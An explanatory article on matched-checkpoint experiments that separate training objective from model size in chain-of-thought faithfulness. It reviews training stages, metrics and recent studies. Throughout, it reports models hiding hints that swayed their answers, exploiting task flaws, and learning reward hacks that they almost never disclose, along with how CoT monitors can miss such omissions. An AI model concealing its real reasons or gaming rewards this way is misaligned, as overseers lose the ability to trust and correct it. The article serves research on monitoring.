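# Matched-checkpoint experiments: separating training objective from model scale in reasoning faithfulness

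## Step-by-step reasoning, faithfulness and the stages of training

A matched-checkpoint experiment compares checkpoints, which are copies of a single language model saved at different points in its training. Two successive checkpoints share an architecture and a training history up to the earlier one, so any difference in their behavior comes from the training between them. Researchers have begun to use these comparisons to study whether a model's written reasoning accurately describes how it reached its answer, and whether that depends more on the model's training or its size.

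A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text so far, and it writes by adding one token at a time. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text it writes before its answer. In an example from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 30% of people in an invented population own at least one television, 24% of those owners have four or more, and the model must find what share of the whole population has four or more. After the prompt "Let's think step by step", the model wrote that 24% of 30% is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, and chose 7.2%. On the set of algebra problems that includes this question, the model answered 28% correctly without a chain of thought and 43% with one.

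In that experiment, a prompt elicited the reasoning chain, which was usually three to six sentences long. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write much longer chains by default, often of thousands of tokens.

### What it means for reasoning to be faithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that Lanham and colleagues borrow. Faithfulness is different from correctness. A chain can give a flawless argument for the right answer even though something else determined that answer, and a chain full of mistakes is faithful if those mistakes led to the wrong answer. The answer may also have been determined before the model wrote the first step, even though the steps come first in the text. Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning post-hoc.

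Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) gives a clear example of unfaithful reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D to a multiple-choice question. When the researchers added made-up metadata pointing to C to the prompt, the model answered C and argued for it in its chain of thought without mentioning the metadata. Across several kinds of hint, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

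The omission matters because people want to use these texts to supervise models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags signs of harmful intent, so that someone can block or review the action. For example, models that exploited flaws in a task have written "Let's hack" in their chains. But if the chain leaves out whatever led to the action, it looks harmless and the monitor passes it. Researchers test for faithfulness in several ways, such as altering the steps to see whether the answer changes, and different tests may disagree.

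### How developers make a reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that really comes next, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token. The loss scores prediction and nothing else. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the whole process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which pretrained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training followed, with the same kind of loss on a smaller and more selective body of text: 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The mix deliberately included instructions and "thinking traces",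 which are chains of thought from other models. The checkpoint at the end of all this is the base model, and everything later is post-training.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts paired with responses and train the model to imitate the responses. The loss is again the cross-entropy formula above, though developers usually apply it only to the response tokens. For a reasoning model, the response includes the full chain of thought, so each token of the chain has its own term in the sum, with the same weight as a token of the final answer.

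Those chains usually come from another model. The Olmo team trained on about 2.3 million examples, with traces largely from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. In this form, it uses the SFT loss and differs from other fine-tuning only in where the text comes from. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into several smaller models that carry its name. These models imitate chains shaped by reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek applied no reinforcement learning to the small models themselves.

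Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs. For a prompt $x$ there is a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, and the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to a whole response, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability assigned by the checkpoint from which DPO started, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the starting checkpoint did. If the responses contain chains of thought, these affect the loss only as part of the whole response.

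What a model learns from DPO therefore depends on how the two responses differ. Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, whose count is the usual measure of its size) and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. Plain SFT on the chosen responses lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

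The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model now writes its own responses, and a program checks them, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against test cases. A correct response typically earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. In the method that the Olmo team and DeepSeek both build on, the model answers each question several times, and training compares each attempt with the others. Olmo's version subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and every token of an attempt receives that attempt's score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an especially simple case, R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Its reward depended only on whether the answer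 was correct and whether the reasoning was between the right tags, not on what the reasoning said.

SFT and RLVR affect the written steps differently. If a chain of reasoning contains a pointless detour, SFT trains the model to reproduce it because it is in the given text. RLVR reinforces the detour when the attempt succeeds and discourages it when the attempt fails, so over many attempts it has a consistent effect only on steps that change the chance of success. SFT also trains the model to reproduce a false account of its reasons if the trace contains one, while RLVR has no way to detect that the account is false.

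There are exceptions, which matter to anyone who wants to use a training stage to isolate one objective. DeepSeek also rewarded the full R1 for the share of words in its chain of thought that were in the intended language, and in a later phase a safety model scored the entire response, including the reasoning. Olmo's reinforcement learning included general chat, which a language model judged.

### Why a training stage might help or harm

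Pretraining teaches a model to use words in their ordinary senses. Korbak and colleagues call this a natural language prior, and without it nobody could read a chain of thought. But people also write many justifications after they have made up their minds, and a model that predicts human text well will have learnt to produce those too.

The case for SFT is that good traces show a model how to break up a problem, check a result and go back when the check fails. But a trace records another system's route to the answer, so the student may learn the wording of a check without the check affecting its own answer. Editing the traces can widen the gap between the written reasoning and how the answer was produced. To prepare R1's first fine-tuning data, DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's raw chains in a natural, conversational style, and then had a language model rewrite more of them to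 match. DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid reasoning style mainly reflects its engineers' choices.

The effect of DPO depends largely on who or what chooses the preferred responses. If they are chosen because they please a reader, training may favour chains that look good over chains that are true. Korbak and colleagues point out that this can happen even when only the final output is scored, because largely the same weights produce both the output and the chain. Olmo's preference pairs contrast a strong model's responses with a weak one's, so training favours whatever distinguishes the two, which presumably includes both sounder reasoning and a more polished style.

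Opinion is most divided over RLVR. Training on hard problems rewards steps that the solution depends on, which should tie the answer more closely to the text. And when no reward depends on the chain's content, a model gains nothing by leaving out an awkward motive. Korbak and colleagues see this as a reason why chains may contain information that a model's outputs would suppress. But a reward for correct answers does not require the chain to be complete or even readable, and R1-Zero drifted into mixing English and Chinese within one chain.

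The evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning more faithful is mixed. When Anthropic trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems with rewards for outcomes, the rate at which it mentioned hints first rose by a relative 63% on one test and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% and 20%. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded wrong answers that a hint had pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that early reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can make chains of thought more informative to a monitor, but that the gain is not universal and depends strongly on the training data. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found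 no material harm from reinforcement learning at the scale used for the leading models of late 2025. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore probably depends on the tasks and rewards used.

### Why size might matter

A larger model may depend less on its written steps. A small model needs some working to multiply 0.24 by 0.3, but a large one may get the product directly and still write out steps that don't affect its answer. Consistent with this, Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied, meaning that the models' answers changed less when the researchers interfered with the steps.

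However, a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning without writing. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Information can return from a late layer to an early one only through a token that the model writes and then reads back. A long enough calculation in which each step needs the previous result must therefore go through the text. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from a propensity to do so on problems that the model could solve without writing.

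On problems that a model can't solve without written steps, larger models may rely on those steps more. A small model loses its place, miscopies a figure, or ignores what it wrote two lines earlier, whereas a large one reads its own working accurately and builds on it. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) reconciles the opposite trends by distinguishing tasks that need the steps from tasks that don't: larger models can skip the steps on tasks they can solve without them, and use them more consistently on tasks they can't.

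Training also raises a model's ability, even when its size stays the same. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. If ability governs how a model uses its reasoning steps, a training stage could alter faithfulness simply by making the model better at the task.

### A dispute that checkpoints can test

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared 16 models and concluded that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, not scale, makes a model's reasoning genuine. Xin compared 25 open models and concluded that how much a model relies on its written steps varies with its size and capability, regardless of post-training.

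Finished models from different companies are poor evidence on this point because they differ in architecture, data, size and post-training, and the companies often don't disclose the details. Published checkpoints remove several of those differences. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters, with the checkpoints and training data from every stage. A researcher can compare the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints at one size, or compare the two sizes at one stage. The release also includes 7-billion-parameter models that, like R1-Zero, went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning, so researchers can study the effect of RLVR without earlier training on another model's traces.

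Two studies have already followed the Olmo 3 stages, with different tests. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) used planted hints and found that concealment of the hint was lowest after SFT and rose again with DPO. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanations help an observer predict its behaviour. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored highest at the end of training, after its longest run of RLVR.

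## What it means to separate training objective from model size

Basu and Chakraborty and Xin each make a claim about what would happen if one thing changed and everything else stayed the same, so the first task is to list the things that can change. Write a model's faithfulness as

$$F = f(N, O, D, C, S),$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $O$ the training objective (the loss or reward), $D$ the training data, $C$ the compute spent on training, and $S$ the checkpoint from which training started. $F$ is a score on one named measure and one set of test questions. A different measure gives a different function.

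### Objective, stage, size and interaction effects

The objective effect is the difference that remains when only $O$ changes:

$$\Delta_O = f(N, O_1, D, C, S) - f(N, O_0, D, C, S).$$

For example, $O_0$ might be the SFT loss and $O_1$ a reward for correct answers. The researcher trains two copies of one checkpoint, one under each objective, on the same problems with the same compute, then subtracts one copy's faithfulness score from the other's.

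In practice the match is never exact. The two runs can train on the same problems but usually not on the same text, because in RLVR the model writes its own responses. Compute is also hard to match. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), NVIDIA's account of a family of open reasoning models, reports that generating responses took up most of the time in each reinforcement learning step. With equal compute, an RLVR run will therefore usually make fewer weight updates than an SFT run.

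Published checkpoints give a different quantity, the stage effect. If a developer trained checkpoint $S_k$ further and got $S_{k+1}$, the stage effect is

$$\Delta_{\text{stage}} = F(S_{k+1}) - F(S_k).$$

Comparing the SFT checkpoint with the RLVR checkpoint trained from it measures the effect of the whole training stage, including whatever the extra data and compute would have done under any objective. In a hypothetical example, disclosure rises by 12 points from the SFT checkpoint to the RLVR checkpoint, and further SFT on the same problems would have raised it by 5. The stage effect is 12 points, and the objective effect is 12 − 5 = 7 points.

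The size effect compares two parameter counts under one training recipe:

$$\Delta_N = f(N_2, O, D, C, S_{N_2}) - f(N_1, O, D, C, S_{N_1}).$$

The starting checkpoint has to change as well, because a model with 32 billion parameters can't start from the weights of one with 7 billion. The best substitute is a checkpoint that went through the same earlier training at the other size. Data and compute can't both be held equal, because a model with four times the parameters needs about four times the compute to process the same tokens. Developers also adjust their training recipes to model size. NVIDIA began fine-tuning its smallest Nemotron with four passes through the reasoning data, but gave the middle one a single pass at a learning rate 20 times lower.

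The interaction is the amount by which the objective effect differs between sizes. With $D$, $C$ and $S$ left out for brevity,

$$I = [f(N_2, O_1) - f(N_2, O_0)] - [f(N_1, O_1) - f(N_1, O_0)].$$

The following numbers are invented. They give dependence, as the percentage of problems on which changing a written step changes the answer.

| | SFT | RLVR | Objective effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20 | 30 | +10 |
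| Large model | 40 | 80 | +40 |
| Size effect | +20 | +50 | Interaction: +30 |

Whether objective or size matters more depends on the starting model. Size matters more for someone starting with the small SFT model, who would gain 10 points by switching to RLVR and 20 by switching to the large model. With the large SFT model, switching to RLVR would gain 40 points and going back to the small model would lose only 20, so the objective matters more. The average effects are 25 points for the objective and 35 for size, which would wrongly suggest to someone with the large SFT model that size matters more.

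The answer also depends on how far apart the two sizes are. If size has a steady effect, comparing 1 billion with 100 billion parameters will make size look more important than comparing 7 billion with 32 billion, even though the objective is unchanged. Percentages are also hard to compare because they stop at 100. A rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% both multiply the odds by a little over 2.5, but the first is 23 points and the second is 7. An interaction measured in percentage points can therefore shrink or vanish on another scale, and a large model that scores near 100% has little room to show a stage effect.

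*DeepSeek-R1* describes an interaction of this kind, though in accuracy rather than faithfulness. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, those with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on the AIME mathematics competition and tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. The starting checkpoint matters as well as the size. In another experiment, DeepSeek started from Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model already specialised in mathematics, and reinforcement learning took it to 22.3% on the 2024 competition, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version.

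### Effects that pass through capability

The total effect of an objective includes everything that follows from adopting it, gains in ability among them. A direct effect excludes the part that passes through ability. Let $K$ be accuracy on the test task, and let $g$ be faithfulness with $K$ as a separate input. The direct effect at accuracy $k$ is

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}(k) = g(N, O_1, D, C, S;\, K = k) - g(N, O_0, D, C, S;\, K = k).$$

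To continue the invented example, suppose that RLVR raises the large model's accuracy from 50% to 70%, and that an SFT model of the same size with 70% accuracy would score 65 on dependence. Then 25 points of the 40-point total effect come from the increase in capability, and the other 15 do not.

A developer choosing a training recipe wants to know the objective's total effect, including any effect through capability, since the added capability comes with the recipe. The dispute over what makes reasoning faithful is mostly about the direct effect, which excludes changes that come through capability. Xin holds that size and post-training change dependence on the reasoning mainly by changing capability. If so, the objective would have a total effect but little direct effect.

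### Four things called scale

Parameter count is an ambiguous measure of model size. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so it is either far larger than a conventional 32-billion-parameter model or about the same size, depending on which count is used.

The number of pretraining tokens is another kind of scale. As Xin points out, the Qwen3 models she tested were all pretrained on 36 trillion tokens whatever their size, but in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families the larger models were pretrained on more tokens than the smaller ones. A size comparison within Gemma 3 therefore changes $D$ and $C$ along with $N$.

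Developers also talk about scaling up post-training. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran for 10,400 steps, and NVIDIA used about 140,000 GPU-hours on the corresponding stage for its largest Nemotron. A longer run raises $C$ without changing $N$ or $O$. If it makes a model more faithful, some people may attribute the improvement to the objective and others to scale.

Finally, a model can write more before it answers. The length of its reasoning is a result of training, so it isn't an input to $f$. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during reinforcement learning without any instruction to write more. Forcing two checkpoints to write chains of equal length will remove any part of the objective's effect that works through length.

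### An argument from finished models

Basu and Chakraborty's March 2026 study is the most direct attempt to settle the question without matched checkpoints. They ask a model to reason step by step, then they delete one sentence of the reasoning and ask for the answer again. They measure necessity, the percentage of sentences whose deletion changes the answer, and sufficiency, the percentage of sentences that yield the answer on their own. They treat reasoning as genuine when necessity is high and sufficiency is low. The two most relevant tasks here are judging whether a film review is positive or negative and solving school mathematics problems.

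1. Necessity shows whether a model uses what it writes.
2. Models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning have high necessity. OpenAI's o4-mini scores 88% on both tasks, and DeepSeek-R1-32B scores 40% on sentiment and 91% on mathematics.
3. General-purpose models from the same companies have low necessity. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 11% and 4%, and GPT-5.4 scores 0.1% and 9%.
4. Writing extra "thinking" text is not enough. On sentiment, Grok-4 scores 1.4% in its reasoning mode and 7.2% without it.
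5. Size does not explain the pattern. MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B both use 10 billion parameters per token, but score 37% and 0% on sentiment, and the 32-billion-parameter R1 beats the 685-billion-parameter V3.2.

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is the strongest predictor of faithfulness in their sample. The table gives necessity for the models the argument depends on, along with the group Basu and Chakraborty assigned each one to.

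| Model | Group in the study | Sentiment (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | RL-trained | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | RL-trained | 39.8 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | RL-trained | 35.6 | 92.5 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | Thinking text, no RL | 6.4 | 88.7 |
| Grok-4 reasoning | Thinking text, no RL | 1.4 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General-purpose | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General-purpose | 0.3 | 10.9 |
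| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 0.1 | 8.8 |
| Small models (average of six) | Small | 8 | 55 |

The weakest part of the study is how it groups the models. According to its methods section, the two R1 models are DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled models had only SFT, so two of the three models in the RL-trained group don't belong there.

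Reinforcement learning did shape the outputs that the distilled models imitated, as Basu and Chakraborty could reply, but that effect reached the models through their data, $D$. Their own objective, $O$, was imitation. The comparison with V3.2 then counts against the argument, because the distilled side of the DeepSeek pair scored high without any reinforcement learning of its own, while V3.2 scored low and probably had it. DeepSeek used both SFT and reinforcement learning on V3, an earlier model in the same line.

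Classifying GPT-OSS-120B as a general-purpose model is also doubtful. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that OpenAI post-trained the smaller GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning techniques from the same family as those used for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. If GPT-OSS-120B was trained similarly, it is a reasoning model with almost no necessity on sentiment.

The classification of Grok-4 is circular. Basu and Chakraborty say that xAI has not disclosed whether the reasoning mode involved reinforcement learning, and that they classified it by its behaviour. They put it outside the RL group because its necessity is low, then use it as evidence that models without reinforcement learning have low necessity. If xAI did use reinforcement learning, Grok-4 is a counterexample.

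The study lists Nemotron-Ultra as not RL-trained, but *Llama-Nemotron* describes large-scale reinforcement learning for this model, with rewards for correct answers and the right format. Moving it into the RL group strengthens the argument on mathematics, where the model's score is 89%, and weakens the argument on sentiment, where its score is 6%. The 89% is hard to interpret because the model answered only 43% of the mathematics problems correctly, and an unreliable model may change its answer after almost any alteration.

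After these corrections, only one of the three company comparisons, o4-mini with GPT-5.4, still supports the conclusion. Both models are closed, and they may differ in every input to $f$.

The premise about size is also flawed. A difference in scores between two models with the same number of active parameters shows that something else matters, but not that size has no effect. The small models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, averaged 55% necessity on mathematics, far above GPT-5.4 and V3.2, as one would expect if small models need to work through school mathematics in writing and large ones don't.

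### What the deletion test measures

Basu and Chakraborty use a calculation to answer the objection that a model might reach its answer by several routes at once, so that deleting one sentence leaves the others intact. If a model has $k$ independent routes, each sufficient, then one deletion can disrupt at most $1/k$ of them, so necessity is at most $1/k$. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on sentiment would then imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for deciding whether a review is positive.

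The calculation gets the inequality backwards. If necessity is at most $1/k$, then $k$ is at most 1 divided by necessity, so a necessity of 0.1% means at most 1,000 routes and is compatible with two. Two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because removing any one sentence still leaves a route to the answer. The test itself provides one route, since its prompt repeats the review next to the remaining sentences and a capable model can judge the review again. Low necessity on an easy task may therefore show that the model is good at the task, rather than that its reasoning played no part in the original answer.

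High necessity can also mislead. With an early version of the answer-extraction program, Claude Opus scored 27% accuracy and 73% necessity on a task that involved sorting news stories by topic. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program, the figures were 86% and 3.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported figures on that task, 36% and 76%, are similar to Claude's before the correction, though Basu and Chakraborty attribute them to the model reaching wrong conclusions rather than to faulty extraction.

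They also acknowledge that they used one style of prompt, did not run every model on every task, and compared their metric with others only in principle. They say the claim about reinforcement learning needs testing on more models, and cite a benchmark, RFEval, on which RLVR lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

Even so, unmatched comparisons can support modest claims. If the scores are sound, the distilled R1 models show that a model can have high necessity on mathematics without reinforcement learning of its own, and Nemotron-Ultra shows that reinforcement learning on reasoning doesn't guarantee high necessity on sentiment. One example is enough to support either claim, but estimating how much the objective contributes requires a comparison in which little else changes.

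### Size across families and within one

Young (2026) reached a similar conclusion about size in *Lie to Me*, also from March 2026, by measuring disclosure instead of dependence. Young put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open reasoning models from nine families, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought showed that the hint was a reason for the switch. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A regression of the disclosure rate on the logarithm of parameter count had an $R^2$ of 0.07, so size accounted for about 7% of the variation between models. Young concluded that training method and model family predict disclosure better than size does.

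That regression uses active parameters and can include only 11 models because ByteDance has not disclosed the size of Seed. Repeating it for the same models with the total parameter counts in Young's list gives an $R^2$ of about 0.55. GPT-OSS-120B, which discloses hints 84.9% of the time, accounts for much of the change. Only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters are active, so it is one of the smallest models by active parameters but one of the larger by total parameters. The higher $R^2$ isn't good evidence that size affects disclosure either, since the two models with the most parameters both come from DeepSeek and may share other causes of disclosure.

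Young did not test training method in the same way. All 12 models had some form of reinforcement learning, so there were none without it to compare them with. Young's evidence on training method comes largely from pairs of models in the same family. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale disclosed more than the older R1 (89.9% against 74.8%), and Qwen3.5-27B disclosed more than the older QwQ-32B (68.3% against 56.3%). But the newer models differ from the older ones in their data as well as their training methods.

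Pooling families can also hide a size effect completely. Imagine three families, again with invented numbers:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion parameters: 60% | 10 billion: 80% |
| B | 10 billion: 50% | 100 billion: 70% |
| C | 100 billion: 40% | 1,000 billion: 60% |

Within each family, a tenfold increase in size adds 20 points, but a regression across all six models gives a slope slightly below zero and an $R^2$ of 0.02, because the families with larger models start from a lower level for other reasons. Xin found a smaller discrepancy for dependence, which tracked size closely within the Qwen3 family ($R^2$ of 0.89) but less closely across three families ($R^2$ of 0.74). Those families reached the same level of dependence at different sizes.

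Young's data include two Olmo models that differ in both size and training. The disclosure rate was 56.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and 81.0% for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 model. Olmo 3.1 is a later release that had a longer run of RLVR, so the gap mixes the effect of size with that of post-training compute. The two rates also rest on different questions, because disclosure is measured only in cases where the hint worked, which happened 580 times for the smaller model and 997 times for the larger. Giving each kind of hint equal weight reduces the gap from 24 percentage points to 19.

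Even the direction of the gap depends on the judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same responses:

| Classifier | Olmo 3 7B (%) | Olmo 3.1 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.9 | 81.0 |
| Keyword patterns, then a panel of three language models | 80.2 | 71.9 |
| Keyword patterns alone | 70.9 | 66.5 |

Claude looked for signs that the answer depended on the hint, while the keyword patterns counted any mention of the hint. The larger model discloses more by Claude's judgement but less by both of the other methods.

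Models in the same family can differ in training objective as well as size. NVIDIA trained three sizes of Llama-Nemotron, but *Llama-Nemotron* reports that only the largest received reinforcement learning for reasoning, partly because distillation had worked better on smaller models in early trials. Anyone comparing the three finished models would therefore attribute the effects of that extra stage to size. With the largest model's checkpoint from before that stage, a researcher could compare all three sizes after SFT alone, then measure the effect of reinforcement learning separately.

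## Ways of measuring faithfulness that can be compared across checkpoints

Two checkpoints of one model differ in fewer ways than two finished models, but the comparison still fails if the metric measures something different at each. A base model may ignore an instruction to reason, while the RLVR checkpoint trained from it writes thousands of tokens, so a score can change even when faithfulness doesn't. Researchers mostly measure dependence, disclosure or predictability.

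### Dependence

Dependence is how far changing the written steps changes the answer. Let $a(x, c)$ be the answer a model gives after reading question $x$ and chain of thought $c$. The simplest test cuts the chain short. If the full chain has $n$ steps and the researcher keeps the first $j$, then

$$T(j) = \Pr\left[a(x, c_{1:j}) \neq a(x, c_{1:n})\right].$$

If cutting each chain of thought off halfway changes 30 answers out of 100, dependence at the halfway point is 30%. Lanham and colleagues used this test, and also inserted mistakes into the reasoning and paraphrased its steps.

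Step necessity, the measure that Basu and Chakraborty used, deletes one step at a time:

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[a(x, c_{-i}) \neq a(x, c)\right],$$

where $c_{-i}$ is the chain without step $i$. In their example, two of the six possible deletions change the answer, so necessity is 33%. One step yields the answer on its own, so sufficiency is 17%. Their combined score is necessity times one minus sufficiency, here 0.28.

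*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses "sufficiency" to mean that the whole chain determines the answer. It treats high sufficiency as good because the prompt should influence the answer through the chain. But Basu and Chakraborty want low sufficiency because they apply the word to single steps.

A deletion leaves a gap that the model may simply fill. An edit puts something wrong in the gap, so the researcher can see whether the error carries through. Xin did this with a puzzle in which four letters sit in four boxes and the model writes out the arrangement after each swap. Suppose the boxes hold B, C, A, D after the second step and the last step swaps boxes 3 and 4. The correct final arrangement is B, C, D, A. If the researcher changes the second step to D, C, A, B, a model that relies on the text will finish with D, C, B, A. The follows-edit rate is

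$$\text{FE} = \frac{\text{edited runs that continue correctly from the edited state}}{\text{all edited runs}}.$$

Xin sorts the other runs into repairs (which return to the true arrangement), other wrong answers, and invalid output. A model that can't track the boxes can't follow an edit either, so she also computes the rate on just the problems where the model's unedited chain was correct up to that step. For the post-trained Qwen3-0.6B, this raises the rate from 18% to 44%.

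Some edits are easier for a model to recover from than others. As Xin points out, an arithmetic mistake in a mathematics chain usually contradicts information still in the question, so a capable model can recompute the figure. In the box puzzle, a model can recover only by redoing every earlier swap without writing anything. Even so, a model that follows the edit may have been running a parallel calculation internally.

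Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, replaced the small edit with a whole argument. They placed a flawed case for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let it continue. Their score for each question is

$$\text{RF} = \chi(o)\,\chi(o')\,\kappa(o, o'),$$

where $o$ is the ordinary output and $o'$ the output after the insertion. $\chi$ is 1 if the reasoning and answer support the same conclusion, or if the output explicitly justifies any change of position. $\kappa$ is 1 if the insertion changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. A model that normally answers B, then argues for D after the insertion and answers D, scores 1. If it argues for D and answers B without explanation, it scores 0.

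But a model that identifies the flaw in its output and returns to B also scores 0, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. This complicates comparisons between SFT and RLVR, because a reward for correct answers encourages a model to catch mistakes. A fall in dependence after RLVR could therefore reflect better checking. Reporting repairs separately, as Xin does, helps to distinguish better checking from answers that depend less on the reasoning.

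### Disclosure

Disclosure is whether the chain mentions an influence known to have moved the answer. The researcher plants a cue, usually one pointing to a wrong option, and counts four things: the number of questions $N$, the number $F$ on which the model chooses the cued option, the number $H$ of those on which the chain doesn't acknowledge the cue, and the number $B$ on which the model chooses the same option with no cue present. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* defines these quantities:

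$$\text{follow rate} = \frac{F}{N}, \qquad \text{concealment} = \frac{H}{F}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{H}{N} - \frac{B}{N}.$$

Suppose a model chooses the cued option on 50 of 200 questions and doesn't mention the cue in 20 of those chains of thought. Without the cue, it would have chosen that option 8 times. The follow rate is 25%, the concealment rate is 40%, and $\Delta$, the rate of concealed following in excess of the baseline, is 6 percentage points.

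The baseline matters because the cue made no difference if the model would have chosen the same option without it. If all 8 of those cases are among the 20 that don't mention the cue, the corrected concealment rate is (20 − 8)/(50 − 8), or 29%. That assumption can fail because a model may mention a cue that merely agrees with its own answer. Corrected rates also become erratic when few answers follow the cue. The study's corrected concealment rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was −0.35 on cues the model had to decode by calculation, even though a real proportion can't be negative.

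Follow rate and concealment measure different things. A model that rarely follows cues is robust to them but may still conceal the few it does follow. Among the 11 finished models in the study, Gemini 3 Flash followed simple cues most often but was in the middle on concealment. GPT-5.5 concealed most but followed them only moderately often.

### Predictability

Predictability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures it with seven datasets turned into two-way questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, sees one question and the first model's answer. It then predicts the first model's answer to a similar question in which, in most of the datasets, at most two features have changed. It does so once without the explanation and once with it. Normalized simulatability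 gain is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

For Qwen3-32B, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. They removed 10.3 of the 28.8 points of error, so NSG was 36%.

Dividing by the remaining error can reverse a ranking. Explanations from Claude Haiku 4.5 added 7.5 points and those from Claude Opus 4.5 added 7.4, but Opus was easier to predict without explanations, so its NSG was higher (28% against 27%). The division also magnifies noise when the baseline is high. A one-point gain gives an NSG of 3% from a baseline of 70%, and 20% from a baseline of 95%.

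The score depends even more on what the predictor knows at the start. In the standard test, Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest NSG of the 18 models. When the researchers tested the Qwen3 family against a baseline in which the predictor saw neither the first answer nor the explanation, Qwen3-0.6B had the highest gain. It almost always chose the same option within a dataset, so seeing a single answer made it much easier to predict. An early checkpoint that keeps choosing the same option could look very faithful or very unfaithful depending on the baseline.

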